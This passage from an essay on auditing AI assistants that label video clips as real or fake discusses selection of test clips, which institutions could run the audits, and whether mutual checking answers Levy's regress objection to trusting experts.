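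Luck is also a bigger problem here than in Goldman's examples. Nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing, because there are countless ways to get it wrong. But a verdict can only be "real" or "fake", so about one guesser in 32 will get five in a row right. A few famous successes are weak evidence that a verifier is reliable.

Outsiders have to choose the clips, because a company that chose its own could pick easy ones. Magnus notes that when the public ridicules a chatbot's answer, the company may fix only that answer, so the test set has to stay secret until the testing is over. Testers should also use the public version of the product, since the developer's interface can give better results.

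For breaking news, auditors could apply Goldman's point about eclipses by saving an assistant's verdicts from the first hours of an event and grading them months later, when the facts are no longer in dispute. Some clips would never be settled, and these are probably the hardest, so the measured error rates would still be somewhat too low.

A user needs only a small part of this record at a time. When the assistant labels a compressed phone video "fake", it could also state how often its current version wrongly flags authentic videos of that kind, who measured that rate, and when.

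### Who could test the verifiers

Fact-checkers already investigate doubtful clips and can explain how they reached their conclusions. But most of the items they choose are false, so they would have to add authentic ones. They also compete with assistants for readers. Rating firms can test many products regularly, but a firm that also sells data or advice to AI companies has a reason not to embarrass those companies, much like the drug-company researchers in Goldman's example.

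Academic auditors usually publish their methods, but they are slow. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues had finished their experiments, so they had to use GPT-5 for the last one. Academics also have an incentive to report striking failures. Only a regulator could require every company to submit each new version for testing, but governments are parties to many of the most important disputes. A ministry of defence, for example, shouldn't decide which war footage the test treats as authentic.

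Companies could test their own products more cheaply and more often than anyone else could. Their test results are useful for finding faults, but are unlikely to persuade people who already distrust the technology sector. Harris expects this group to resist detectors too.

Each of these bodies has some conflict of interest, so it would be better to divide the work. A regulator could require access, fact-checkers and academics could assemble the clips, and a rating firm could run the tests. A rival firm could then repeat a sample of the tests.

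### Whether this only moves the problem back a step

A user who can't judge an assistant probably can't judge its auditor either, and if each auditor needs another auditor, the chain never ends. Levy makes this objection to all five kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. In a lasting dispute, both sides have experts with impressive credentials, and each side accuses the other of bias. People who reject climate science even dispute the temperature record. A layperson would need expertise to settle any of this. In Levy's view, the evidence therefore only extends trust from sources that people already trust to new ones, and can't help someone who doesn't know whom to trust or who trusted the wrong sources to begin with.

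In *Experts*, Grundmann argues that relying on expert agreement is circular, because laypeople must first know who the experts are. Grundmann proposes starting with how scientists are selected. Science at its best selects its members through training, open competition and criticism, and laypeople can know this without understanding the research. They can therefore treat scientists as experts in a minimal sense, follow the consensus among those who judge independently, and withdraw their trust if they learn that this procedure has broken down, for example through fraud or the exclusion of dissenters.

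Verifiers could be checked in a similar way. Auditors can check each other, and users can check a few points themselves, so there is no need for an endless chain in which each verifier is more trustworthy than the last. Suppose an auditor publishes its clips and grades after each round of testing, and 30% of the grades are wrong. Someone who investigated ten random clips would have a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong grade. Very few users will do this, but journalists and competing companies have good reasons to, and auditors will have a reason to be careful if they know someone might check.

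Mutual checking works only if the checkers could have disagreed. Three auditors that draw their clips from one database will share its mistakes, just as models trained on the same text do. Levy is right that outsiders struggle to judge how independent experts are of one another in a field such as climate science. Independence is easier to judge when the checkers have opposing interests that everyone can see. If an assistant's developer and its main competitor publish the same false-alarm rate, a user has some reason to believe it without understanding how either company measured it.

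Levy also concedes that when a track record is easy to understand, disputes about it tend not to last. Many clips are easy to check because, within days, the person in the video appears in public or a second camera angle turns up, and people who argued about the clip can see who was right. Users can judge a record of such cases with much less trust in auditors than they would need for a record of verdicts on contested war footage.

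This ends the regress for someone who will trust a verifier when given a good reason. It won't persuade someone who thinks the developers, their competitors, the fact-checkers and the universities are all lying together. That person might still accept the result if they checked a few settled clips themselves, so auditors should make that possible without special tools or an account.
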